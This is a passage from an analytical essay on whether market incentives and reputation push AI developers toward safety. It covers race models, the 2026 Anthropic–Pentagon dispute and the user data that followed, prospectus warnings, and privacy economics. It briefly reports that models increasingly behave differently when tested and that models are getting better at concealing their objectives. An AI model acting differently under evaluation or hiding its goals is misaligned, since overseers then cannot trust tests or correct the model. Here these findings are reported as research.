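Armstrong and his co-authors also found that knowing more about rivals can make the race more dangerous. If the two teams know each other's skill, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent. The leading team then takes only as much care as its lead allows, which is very little when the other team is close behind. A company with a long lead can be careful without falling behind, and Amodei has described the Mythos delay as using up part of such a lead.

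The model has no customers, so a team that cuts safety risks only the failure of its own AI. In the model, safety also always slows a team down. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, instead give each firm limited resources to divide between speed and safety. They too find that adding firms makes the race more dangerous, because each firm moves resources from safety to speed.

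They also identify a critical number of firms above which a firm can expect to lose, rather than benefit, from reaching AGI because the risk of catastrophe is so high. Firms race anyway. In an account of the research published by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

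Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When the number of firms is below this critical number, it can also reduce the risk of catastrophe, since firms spend some of the money on safety, but above that number it increases the risk. The result applies only loosely to a trust premium, which goes to one company rather than to all, but it is a reason to doubt that a company that earns more by being trusted will always spend the extra money on safety.

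### When is it worth promising to go slower?

A company that could bind itself to a slower pace might get its rivals to slow down too. UChicago Harris reports that in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, a firm can sometimes gain by credibly committing to spend more on safety and move more cautiously. Its rivals then slow down, and the safer race can leave every firm better off. This resembles the race to the top, but it doesn't depend on customers or recruits. Rivals slow down because they face less pressure, and they must believe the careful firm won't speed up again after they do.

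*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three equal companies that divide their computing power among customers, safety research and the development of stronger models. Developing faster improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize, but adds to the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out all three. In the main scenario, which uses assumed numbers, companies that race take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe on the way. If they all followed a shared rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6 per cent.

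If only one company adopts the slow pace, the other two cut the share of computing power they devote to stronger models from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent, a drop 27 per cent as large as the one under the common rule. Anthropic raised a related concern about acting alone when it dropped its pledge to pause.

Rivals may even speed up in response to a small act of restraint. When one company slows, each rival becomes more likely to win, so it has more to lose from a catastrophe and more reason to be cautious. But with three or more companies, each month of extra speed also raises a rival's chance of winning by more than before. Gan finds that rivals slow down only if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times as large as what each company would keep without winning, where *N* is the number of companies. With two companies, the rival always slows. With three,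 the prize must be more than three times as large, and with four, more than eight times.

Promising to put more resources into safety doesn't solve the problem either if companies can still choose their speed. When Gan raises the share of computing power that all three companies devote to safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the companies also raise the share they devote to stronger models, from 50 to 75 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls only from 75 to 54 per cent. Gan expects that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, will not slow the race, because it provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed.

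The companies in Gan's model earn nothing from customers during the race, so they lose no revenue by taking computing power away from them. Real companies would lose sales, which might restrain them. The model therefore leaves open what a trust premium could add, but it does show how large the premium would have to be. A company in the model will accept a month's delay only if the delay removes more than 33 times as much risk as the industry as a whole would require. Most of that difference comes from the prize. The ratio falls to about 7 if the chance of catastrophe is assumed to be 25 per cent.

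### Promises that rivals enforce

Competing developers might also make promises to each other. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2022) studies such promises with evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy whoever is earning the most. In its model, two developers race for a large prize. Safe development costs more and is slower, but an unsafe developer may suffer a setback that destroys everything it has gained. If unsafe development is one and a half times as fast and the chance of a setback is between about 33 and 78 per cent, unsafe development spreads even though everyone would do better if all developers were safe.

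Han and his co-authors then let the developers sign a pledge to be safe. Those that refuse face no penalty for taking risks. If a developer signs and then cuts corners, the other developer or an outside institution can punish it by slowing it down. When punishment harms the punisher little and the cheat a lot, developers that sign, keep their word and punish cheats do best over part of the conflict range. When it harms both equally, developers that sign and cheat can survive.

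The signers that succeed in this model act safely only if the other side also signs, and they race against anyone who refuses. Their pledge is therefore quite different from a public promise that a company keeps whatever its rivals do. Han and colleagues suggest that damage to a company's public reputation could serve as the punishment for breaking the pledge. But punishment in their model works by slowing the company down, and losing customers would do that only if it left the company with less money for research.

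### Companies that are behind

A race might put the most pressure on the companies that are losing. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in that position. They paired up 338 people online and had each play a company developing a technology. Each round, players chose either safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20 per cent chance of ending it. The player who went furthest won 100 points. But winners could lose everything in a setback, and this was more likely if they had chosen unsafe development more often. The maximum risk of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

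The experimenters expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but found no significant difference. Players' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either, but their opponent's last move did. Among players who were level in the race and had just played safe, the odds of switching to unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it.

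The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Players who were behind chose unsafe development more often, but the effect of race position was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for both patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they warn against treating them as causal. The game had no customers, no public promises and no harm to outsiders. It supports the idea that one company's carelessness can spread to its rivals, but it offers little evidence on whether a reputation with buyers would stop this.

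Companies that are behind may also have less reputation to protect. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) models a market in which the public and regulators judge a new AI company less strictly than an established one. Each company trains a simple statistical model and chooses how to split its data between teaching the model to perform well and teaching it to be safe. The established company must meet a stricter safety standard to avoid damage to its reputation, which lowers its model's performance. A newcomer can then outperform it with much less data, and needs only a finite amount even if the established company has unlimited data.

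Jagadeesan and colleagues assume, rather than show, that newcomers face a weaker safety standard. The assumption seems reasonable for a little-known company with few users, but less so for a newcomer that sells to banks or hospitals, which may want more proof of safety from a supplier they don't know. Where the assumption holds, customers who punish only well-known companies for unsafe behaviour make it easier for less careful newcomers to catch up. An established company can then lower its own standards or accept losing some of its lead.

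### Errors that hurt the customer

Competition can still produce a lot of spending on safety when an AI system's mistakes cost its business customers money. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The provider first decides how much to spend on making its model safer, then bargains with each agency over the price of access. The agencies then decide how much to spend on further safety training and how much to sell.

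Tsoy finds that the agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency whose chatbot makes fewer costly mistakes has lower costs, so it can take business from the others. Part of its gain is their loss, so safety is worth more to each agency than to all of them together. But competition doesn't always increase total spending on safety, because it also lowers the agencies' profits.

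The provider does the safety work once for every agency, but it may spend too little because bargaining gives it only part of the gain. Suppose that extra training would cost the provider 10 and save each of five agencies 3. The total saving is 15, so the training is worth doing. But if the provider can capture only half of the saving through higher fees, it earns 7.5, too little to cover the training, so it does not do it. The agencies would gain by paying the provider more, but each bargains separately and none arranges it. In the model, a legal minimum can raise spending on safety, although a very strict one might drive the provider out of the market.

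Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that more training data can reduce. The main version of the model also assumes that accidents do not damage the provider's reputation, which is hardly true of a company that advertises its trustworthiness. An extension that makes the provider liable for accidents gives similar results. These results don't show that the market would pay for safeguards against biological weapons, because the agencies invest in safety to avoid losing money from mistakes, and they might not lose any from an attack on strangers.

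### Why customers pay little to protect outsiders

The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes several kinds of harm that can affect people who are not customers of an AI company. Criminals use AI for scams, fraud and blackmail, and groups linked to governments use it to help with cyberattacks. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

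An invented example shows why customers might not pay for such safeguards. Suppose a safeguard makes an AI assistant slightly less useful, which costs each of its 1,000 business customers $1, and prevents $50,000 of harm spread evenly over 10 million people and businesses. The benefit is fifty times the total cost. But each customer's share of the prevented harm is only half a cent, so a customer that considers only its own interests would prefer the assistant without the safeguard.

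Some customers have more at stake, such as a bank that buys an AI model and also fears that criminals will use the same model to attack it. But refusing to buy a poorly protected model does not protect the bank, because the criminals can still use it. The bank benefits only if the provider improves its safeguards for everyone, and losing one contract among a thousand is unlikely to make the provider do that. If other customers do persuade the provider, the bank gets the protection without helping to bring it about, which economists call free-riding.

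Even customers willing to pay more for safety would struggle to tell which provider to reward. Bengio and colleagues report that testing before release has become less reliable because models more often distinguish tests from real use and behave differently in each.

Companies nevertheless added safeguards against biological weapons in 2025, when most risk management was voluntary. Customers' self-interest is a poor explanation for this. Concern about the harm itself, pressure from staff, the prospect of regulation and fear of what a disaster would do to the industry all seem more likely.

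### Could one accident ruin the market for everyone?

Fear of a backlash against the whole industry is the main reason to think a race might not destroy the incentive to be careful. If a serious accident led governments to ban advanced AI, or the public to refuse to use it, every developer would lose its business. Bengio and colleagues note that misuse and malfunctions can erode trust and slow the adoption of AI. A company that feared this would have a commercial reason to prevent harm to outsiders, even if its customers never asked it to.

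The earlier example gives an idea of how strong this reason might be. Suppose three equal companies are competing for the prize of 10,000, and an accident would destroy it for all of them. Each company's one-in-three chance of winning is worth about 3,333. If skipping tests adds one percentage point to the risk of an accident, the company loses about 33 in expected value but gains 100 from a better chance of winning. It will run the tests only if skipping them adds more than about three percentage points to the risk. This threshold is the same for a prize of any size, because a larger prize raises the gain from skipping tests and the possible loss in proportion. The threshold is higher for a company that is less likely to win. With a 5 per cent chance, a company would run the tests only if skipping them added more than 20 percentage points to the risk.

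*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. It argues that because a catastrophe would harm every competitor, the harm cancels out when each decides whether to race. This reasoning applies to a company that believes its rivals will take the same risks whatever it does. But if the company's own tests reduce the total risk, as they do in the example, the harm doesn't cancel out completely, and the company still has a reason to be careful.

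Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, show when the fear of a shared disaster could stop a race. In their model, two firms keep advancing their technology until they choose to stop permanently. Each earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does, and any advance at the frontier risks a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. While the risk is low compared with the profit from advancing, a firm keeps advancing whatever the other does. Once the risk is high enough, each would rather stop, provided the other stops too.

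Company leaders have described their position similarly. Fudenberg and Koh quote an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined it. Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

In the model, the firms don't need an agreement if each can see immediately when the other has stopped. A firm that stops then knows that its rival will notice and do the same, so neither goes beyond a certain point. Both may keep racing until disaster if each learns of the other's stopping too slowly, or if each suspects that the other will never stop, however dangerous the race becomes. Armstrong and his co-authors found that knowing how capable a rival is made a race more dangerous, but in this model it helps to know quickly that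 a rival has stopped. Evidence that a company is keeping its promise to slow down may therefore be more useful to its competitors than to its customers.

Careful companies can't protect the market by themselves, since a reckless competitor can cause an accident that ruins it. A company that fears such an accident therefore has a commercial reason to want rules that bind everyone. In the UChicago Harris account, Bueno de Mesquita similarly says that firms may support regulation because common limits relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up.

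## Do buyers of AI reward trustworthiness?

How much a company will give up to keep a promise depends on how many customers it would lose by breaking it. Economists can't work out that number from theory. They can rarely estimate it from ordinary sales figures either, because AI companies keep changing their models, prices and promises at the same time. But in February 2026, two AI companies gave different public answers to the same customer within hours of each other. This was close to a natural experiment, in which events rather than a researcher cause two similar cases to be treated differently, so the results can be compared.

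### Anthropic refuses and OpenAI signs

The US Department of Defense was an Anthropic customer, but the company did not allow it to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which can attack without a human decision. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store*, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to end Anthropic's contract and label it a national security risk unless it permitted "all lawful purposes". Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, refused.

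On Friday 27 February Anthropic lost the contract. President Trump ordered every federal agency to phase out its technology within six months. Hegseth then announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government usually reserves for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Hours later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that his company had reached its own agreement with the Pentagon, worth up to $200 million.

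The two companies' positions were closer than the later protests suggested. Altman said that OpenAI's agreement contained the same core limits Anthropic had demanded, and Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* also describes the two sets of limits as similar. Few users could have judged which would work better in practice, but they could easily see that Anthropic had refused and lost a contract while OpenAI had signed. Such an expensive refusal is easier to believe than the wording of an agreement that no outsider has tested.

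### What users did that weekend

Some ChatGPT users reacted at once. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) cites estimates from Sensor Tower, which tracks app use, that 295 per cent more people in the US uninstalled ChatGPT on Saturday 28 February than on the day before. Claude reached first place in Apple's US App Store the same day, and on Monday it had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time.

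| Change from the day before, US | Friday 27 February | Saturday 28 February | Sunday 1 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude downloads | +37% | +51% | – |
| ChatGPT downloads | +14% | −13% | −5% |
| Claude daily users | +12% | +5% | +8% |
| ChatGPT daily users | – | −13% | −5% |

Claude's downloads doubled in two days, while ChatGPT's ended the weekend about 6 per cent below their Thursday level. Google's Gemini, which had no part in the dispute, offers a rough comparison. Its US downloads rose by 9 per cent over the same period, compared with a usual daily rise of 2 per cent, so a general rise in interest in AI apps can explain only a small part of Claude's gain. Some of Gemini's gain may have come from people leaving ChatGPT.

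The number of users lost when uninstalls rise by 295 per cent depends on how many people uninstall the app on a normal day. Suppose an app has 1 million users and 1,000 of them normally delete it each day. A 295 per cent rise brings the number to 3,950, and about 99.6 per cent of users still have the app that evening. Sensor Tower found that uninstalls from 28 February to 3 March averaged three times their usual level. In the example, that would mean 12,000 deletions in four days instead of 4,000, an extra loss of 0.8 per cent of users. People who delete an app can also keep their account and reinstall it later.

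The falls in ChatGPT's daily use need similar care, because some people use it for work and open it less at weekends. Its US daily users fell by 13 per cent on the Saturday, but Sensor Tower found that they were only 2 per cent lower than a week earlier. The weekly comparison is probably a better measure of how many people the deal drove away in the first few days.

Sensor Tower estimated that ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large as Claude's. On Monday 2 March, Claude's daily users worldwide rose by 10 per cent and ChatGPT's by 3 per cent. If the 60-to-1 ratio also holds for daily users, ChatGPT gained about 18 users that day for every one Claude gained. The App Store ranking doesn't show this because it reflects how fast people are downloading an app, not how many use it. ChatGPT soon regained first place, and 9to5Mac's *ChatGPT returns to the top of the App Store* calls the backlash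 "short-lived".

### Other reasons to choose Claude

Claude was already becoming more popular. Sensor Tower ranked it 124th in the App Store on 28 January. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, it had reached 42nd by the time Anthropic released its Super Bowl advertisements, which mocked OpenAI's decision to put advertising in ChatGPT. It first entered the top ten on 13 February, two weeks before the height of the Pentagon dispute. Anthropic had also released several new products for businesses, and a new feature let people transfer their saved information from another assistant.

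The sources disagree about how much of the advertising effect remained by late February. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that Claude stayed in the top ten after the advertisements. Lee reports that it climbed more than 20 places to first between 22 and 28 February, so it was outside the top ten on the 22nd. The two may be using different charts. If Lee's ranking is the better guide, the effect of the advertisements had partly worn off, and the dispute accounts for more of the final jump.

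Even the users who switched because of the dispute were not necessarily rewarding Anthropic for keeping a promise, since some gave a political reason. Axios reports that people calling for a boycott cited a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a group supporting Trump. Trump's attack on Anthropic as a "Radical Left AI company" may have made it more appealing to those users. A company with equally strict limits might have gained far fewer customers if it had not clashed with an unpopular politician.

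The weekend is still evidence that some buyers care about more than what a product does for them. Claude was much the same product on Saturday as on Thursday, yet far more people wanted it. Some may have feared being surveilled themselves, but few American chatbot users expect to be the target of an autonomous weapon. At least some of them were apparently willing to change products over harm to other people.

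### Did the effect last?

Usage figures from later in 2026 show that both companies kept growing. In June, TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) reported Sensor Tower's finding that ChatGPT had passed a billion monthly app users faster than any previous app. This makes it unlikely that the boycott seriously damaged the company.

However, ChatGPT was losing market share well before the dispute. Estimates by Apptopia, another app-tracking firm, cited by 9to5Mac, show its share of daily US users of AI apps falling from 69.1 per cent in January 2025 to 45.3 per cent in January 2026, while Gemini's rose from 14.7 to 25.1 per cent. Much of the share ChatGPT lost in the year before the dispute therefore went to Google, which had not made trust its main selling point. *ChatGPT's market share goes below 50% for the first time* (Sunil, 2026) describes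 Gemini and Claude gaining users at ChatGPT's expense in June, but it must use a different measure, because Apptopia's figure was already below 50 per cent in January.

Claude's growth was much more striking in revenue than in users. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Claude移动端7月收入9720万美元，同比增幅近1200%* (2026) published estimates by the research firm AppMagic of what people spend through Apple's and Google's app stores:

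| | Claude | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in January 2026 | $7.5 million | about $244 million |
| Revenue in July 2026 | $97.2 million | $312.2 million |
| Downloads in July 2026 | 16.6 million | 77.8 million |

In January Claude earned about 3 cents in the app stores for each dollar that ChatGPT earned. By July it earned 31 cents. In a Chinese app ranking from November, in 新浪网's *全球AI App收入榜单来了，Claude用8%的用户收到21%的钱* (2026), Claude had 8 per cent as many users as ChatGPT but received 21.8 per cent of the money.

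Claude's high revenue per user may be due to the kind of customers it first attracted rather than to people paying more for an AI they trust. Its early customers were mostly programmers and businesses, and people who use an assistant for paid work have more reason to buy an expensive subscription. The estimates also leave out subscriptions bought on the web, business contracts and sales to software developers, so they cover only part of either company's income.

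New users of Claude also stayed longer. The web traffic firm Similarweb found that 45 per cent of new users of Claude's website were still using it six months later, up from 25 per cent (Rijo, 2026, *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds*). Anyone who joined in protest at the end of February would have reached six months at the end of August. If most of that group had left, the rate would probably have fallen once the figures included them. But Anthropic released much stronger models in the meantime, which gave people a reason to stay whatever had first brought them. The 0.46 per cent figure for paid traffic also does not rule out an effect of the television campaign, since viewers who type in the address afterwards count as direct visitors, and 73.6 per cent of visits were direct.

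The dispute probably introduced many people to Claude, and some of them stayed. It is impossible to tell from national totals how many would have come anyway because of the new models or the advertisements. Separating these causes would require following individual users who switched that weekend and comparing them with people who joined a month earlier.

### What the refusal cost

Anthropic says that the supply-chain designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The company made this claim while suing the government, so it had a strong reason to stress its losses. But the figure suggests that refusing cost Anthropic far more than the contract itself, which was worth at most $200 million.

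Anthropic's gains from consumers were probably smaller than that. Claude's app-store revenue rose by about $90 million a month between January and July. If the dispute had caused the entire rise, which is very unlikely, it would have brought in roughly $1.1 billion over a year at the July rate. This estimate excludes any gains in web subscriptions and business sales, so the refusal might still have paid for itself. But no available figure shows that it did, and Amodei could not have known in February how the public would react.

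The courts have reached different results because Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged each designation separately. On 27 August, federal judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation, as Weinger (2026) reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*. Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order barring military contractors from doing business with Anthropic. In her view, the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its opinions. The Pentagon could still choose another supplier, as Popular AI (2026) explains in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*. A week after the ruling, a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklisting despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, took the officials'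 statements as a sign of disagreement within the administration.

The second designation has survived so far. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld it by two votes to one. Lin's ruling stayed in effect because it concerned the other law, according to Ordonez (2026), in *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the court's judges to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to the summary in Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The judges had not answered by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that they would probably agree, since the full court had reversed rulings that favoured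 the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The appeals court majority accepted that Claude's restrictions could make it unreliable in military operations, for example if the model shut down unexpectedly. So the Pentagon trusted Anthropic less because of the same limits that made some consumers trust it more. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, objecting that the law does not treat "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk. On this view, a contractor that states its limits openly is very different from one that might secretly sabotage its product.

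A company can lose customers by keeping its word. The Pentagon left Anthropic for this reason, and it had the power to drive away other buyers as well. Economic models of reputation mostly count the buyers who leave when a company breaks its word, but a company deciding whether to keep a promise also has to consider the cost of losing buyers who dislike it. That cost can be large when the buyer is a government.

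### What Anthropic tells investors about its customers

Most of Anthropic's business is with companies, which do not choose suppliers from an App Store ranking. In October 2026, Anthropic filed a prospectus, the document that a company must publish before it first sells shares to the public. In this *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic says that its "safety-focused positioning" may attract buyers and that it could lose them if they came to see it as less focused on safety.

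Anthropic also warns in the prospectus that the same positioning could lose it business. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*, quotes its warning of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" over its stance on safety. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports another warning that the Pentagon dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the courts decide. Customers might delay buying, decide not to buy, or ask for extra protection in their contracts.

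A business buyer could have such worries while fully approving of the refusal. For example, a firm that builds Claude into a product for government agencies has to consider whether the agencies will be allowed to use it, and might choose a supplier that is less likely to be banned.

These warnings are weak evidence of what customers do. Companies list possible problems in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, and Anthropic's list runs to about 94 pages. Such a list includes ways to lose money but not how likely each one is. The warnings do show that Anthropic's managers and lawyers think its reputation for safety is valuable enough to tell investors it could be lost.

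In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic tries to reassure investors in its prospectus by sounding like a normal business and playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also infers that the company will not slow its development alone. It will accept outside evaluators inside the company, but it wants the rest of Amodei's proposals for pacing AI development to apply to the whole industry. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic says in the filing that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. This belief would give Anthropic a strong reason to keep any delay short, however much its customers value caution.

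By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. It can therefore afford to lose some sales this quarter to protect later ones. But it has also committed to spending about $800 billion on computing power, which it can hardly pay for unless its revenue keeps growing quickly.

### Do customers just want the newest model?

Anthropic has also told investors that more than 80 per cent of its revenue came from models released within the previous six months. This may suggest that buyers choose models for their capability and give little weight to the company's reputation.

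The 80 per cent figure cannot show whether buyers reward trustworthiness, because it counts changes from one Claude model to another and leaves out changes between companies. If all of Anthropic's customers chose it purely because they trusted it and would never consider a rival, they would still move to its latest model as soon as it came out, because the new one does more. They would do the same if they cared only about capability, so nearly all revenue would come from recent models in both cases.

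Growth also raises the share of revenue that comes from recent models. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45 per cent in the third quarter, more slowly than before, but at that rate it would still more than double in two quarters. If all the additional spending went to new models, they would bring in over half of revenue even if every existing customer kept using an old model.

Trust might even help customers upgrade quickly. A bank that has to test each new model for months before using it will spend little on models less than six months old, while a bank that relies on its supplier's testing can switch in a week. But the bank is mostly relying on the supplier to check that the model gives accurate answers and protects the bank's data, and may hardly have thought about whether the model could help someone attack a power station.

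A better test is what happens when a rival's models improve and Anthropic's reputation for safety stays roughly the same. The third quarter came close. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that revenue reached $17 billion but grew more slowly, and that the company returned to an operating loss. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown mainly to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals' models. Users disliked several of Anthropic's models, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentions complaints about how long Anthropic kept data from customers using its Fable model, and a possible summer dip in demand.

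If Mowshowitz is right, many buyers compare capability closely enough that a good reputation does not keep them for long. Still, Anthropic grew 45 per cent in three months, so it was hardly losing its customers. Price presumably matters too. 凤凰网 cites an estimate from the summer that an OpenAI model scored one point below Anthropic's best on a general index of ability and cost less than half as much. Customers who kept paying for the Anthropic model must have valued something besides the score. They may have valued trust, but they could equally have valued better performance on their own tasks or not having to rewrite software to use another model.

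Developers who can change models easily seem to put less weight on a supplier's reputation. OpenRouter is a service that lets them switch between many companies' models with almost no effort or expense. In February, the month of the dispute, its most used model came from MiniMax, a Chinese company, and Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 came fifth, according to Axios. This shows how some buyers choose when they are free to switch, but OpenRouter's customers are not typical business buyers, and many large firms buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI.

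The rapid turnover of models affects the incentive to keep promises in two opposite ways. It strengthens the incentive because customers often reconsider their choice, so a company that lost their trust might lose its revenue within months rather than years. But turnover also makes it more expensive to hold a model back, especially if most of a company's income comes from its newest models. If a company delays a model for four months to wait for better safeguards, as Anthropic did with Mythos, the model may face much stronger competition when it goes on sale. A few months' delay can use up much of the period in which it would have been ahead.

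### What people say and what they pay for

Anyone can say in a survey that safety matters to them without giving anything up. The February protests ranged from gestures that also required no sacrifice to spending money. A Reddit post calling on people to cancel ChatGPT received 30,000 upvotes, and an Instagram account promoting a boycott gained about 10,000 followers. On 2 March, ChatGPT received more than 5,000 one-star reviews. OpenAI had 900 million weekly users at the time, so even if each of these actions came from a different person, the protesters amounted to about one user in 20,000.

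Uninstalling an app takes slightly more commitment, and paying for a rival takes more still. Sensor Tower found that Claude's in-app subscription revenue rose by 28 per cent on the Friday and 25 per cent on the Saturday, or about 60 per cent over the two days. This is the best evidence in the episode that some people would pay for a product from a company whose conduct they approved of. But the two companies charged similar prices, so it suggests which one people preferred without showing how much more they would have paid Anthropic than OpenAI for the same service.

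The difference matters because a seller stays honest only if the premium is large enough. In the earlier example based on Shapiro's model, buyers had to pay a premium of 40 to stop the seller from skipping a test. A survey might find that nine in ten buyers consider testing important. If each would pay only 2 extra for it, the seller would still earn more by skipping the test.

Researchers can use a choice experiment to estimate how much more buyers would pay for a trustworthy product. They ask each participant to choose between several pairs of products that differ in price and several other features, then calculate from the choices how much money each feature is worth to buyers. For AI, one contract might cost $20 per user and come with no outside safety testing, while another costs $23 and includes it. The answers are more believable if participants know that the researchers will pick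 one of their choices at random and make them buy it. Otherwise, participants can choose the responsible option every time without having to pay for it.

The experiment would also need to separate features that people often group under "safety". A company buying an AI assistant gains directly from accurate answers, but hardly at all from safeguards against biological weapons. If the researchers offered a single feature called "safe and trustworthy", buyers might pay $5 for it because they wanted fewer mistakes, and a developer could earn the whole $5 by improving accuracy without strengthening its weapons safeguards.

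Existing sales figures also do not separate buyers who want reliability from buyers who want protection for outsiders. The Pentagon dispute concerned harm to outsiders, but users learned about it from days of headlines after one company openly refused and another openly signed. Tests for catastrophic risks seldom produce such a clear public contrast, and their results are becoming harder to interpret. Anthropic warns in its prospectus, Nolan reports, that its models have become better at concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result". Customers willing to pay for a safer model may then have to rely on a supplier that is unsure whether its model is safer.

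## Which privacy promises have companies kept, and why?

Companies were selling privacy long before AI developers began to sell safety, and customers have trouble checking either. Users of a private email service, for example, cannot see whether its staff read their messages. But a privacy promise should be easier to sell than a safety promise, because breaking it mainly harms the company's own users.

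Apple, the messaging app Signal, the email provider Proton and the search engine DuckDuckGo all advertise privacy, and each has come under pressure to give some of it up. Such a promise might last because the company makes money without using people's data, because its product is designed to keep the data out of its reach, or because its owners can't profit from breaking it.

### When privacy is the more profitable choice

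Casadesus-Masanell and Hervas-Drane (2015), in *Competing with Privacy*, modelled companies that can earn money either by charging users or by exploiting what they know about them, usually for advertising. They call the second source disclosure, even if the data never leaves the company. Suppose that a user values a service at *v*, gives the company an amount *y* of personal information and pays a price *p*. If the company's level of disclosure is *s*, between 0 and 1, the user's benefit is

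*v* × *y* × (1 − *y* − *s*) − *p*.

Giving some information makes the service more useful, as when a map app uses its user's location, but each further piece adds less, and the company's disclosure of the information reduces the benefit. At disclosure level *s*, users do best by providing an amount *y* = (1 − *s*)/2. If the company discloses nothing, they provide 0.5 and will pay up to *v*/4. If it sets disclosure at 0.5, they provide 0.25 and will pay only up to *v*/16, but the company also earns *s* × *y* = 0.125 from the data.

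A company with no rivals can charge users the full amount. If *v* is 1, it earns 0.25 per user by disclosing nothing and about 0.19 with disclosure at 0.5. If *v* is 0.5, the figures are 0.125 and about 0.16. Disclosing nothing is therefore more profitable when users value the service highly compared with what advertisers will pay for the data.

In the model, two companies with identical privacy policies can compete only on price, and their profits disappear. They usually do better by choosing different policies. One discloses little or no user data and appeals to the users who value the service most, while the other discloses more and attracts everyone else with a free or subsidised service. The company that discloses less has the larger profits and market share only if users' willingness to pay is high on average. If nearly all users value the service very highly, both companies stop disclosing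 data, become identical and make no profit. This is a problem for the idea of a race to the top, because a company earns extra from privacy only while its rival offers less of it.

The model explains why a company would make a privacy promise, but not why it would keep one. Casadesus-Masanell and Hervas-Drane assume that users know each company's policy and that no company can share more of their data after collecting it, since regulation and concern for reputation deter it. They give the example of Toysmart, an American online shop that had promised never to share customers' information. When Toysmart went bankrupt in 2000, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, blocked it from selling that information.

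Without this assumption, a company has a strong incentive to break its promise. Users give the most information to a company that promises to disclose none of it, so the most trusted company also has the most to sell. A company that had collected 0.5 from each user could break its promise and earn up to 0.5 at once, twice the 0.25 it earns honestly in a period when *v* is 1. Under the earlier rule for reputations, with a discount factor of 0.9, it would keep its promise only if users had at least a 22 per cent chance of detecting the breach in each period.

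### A promise that rivals paid for

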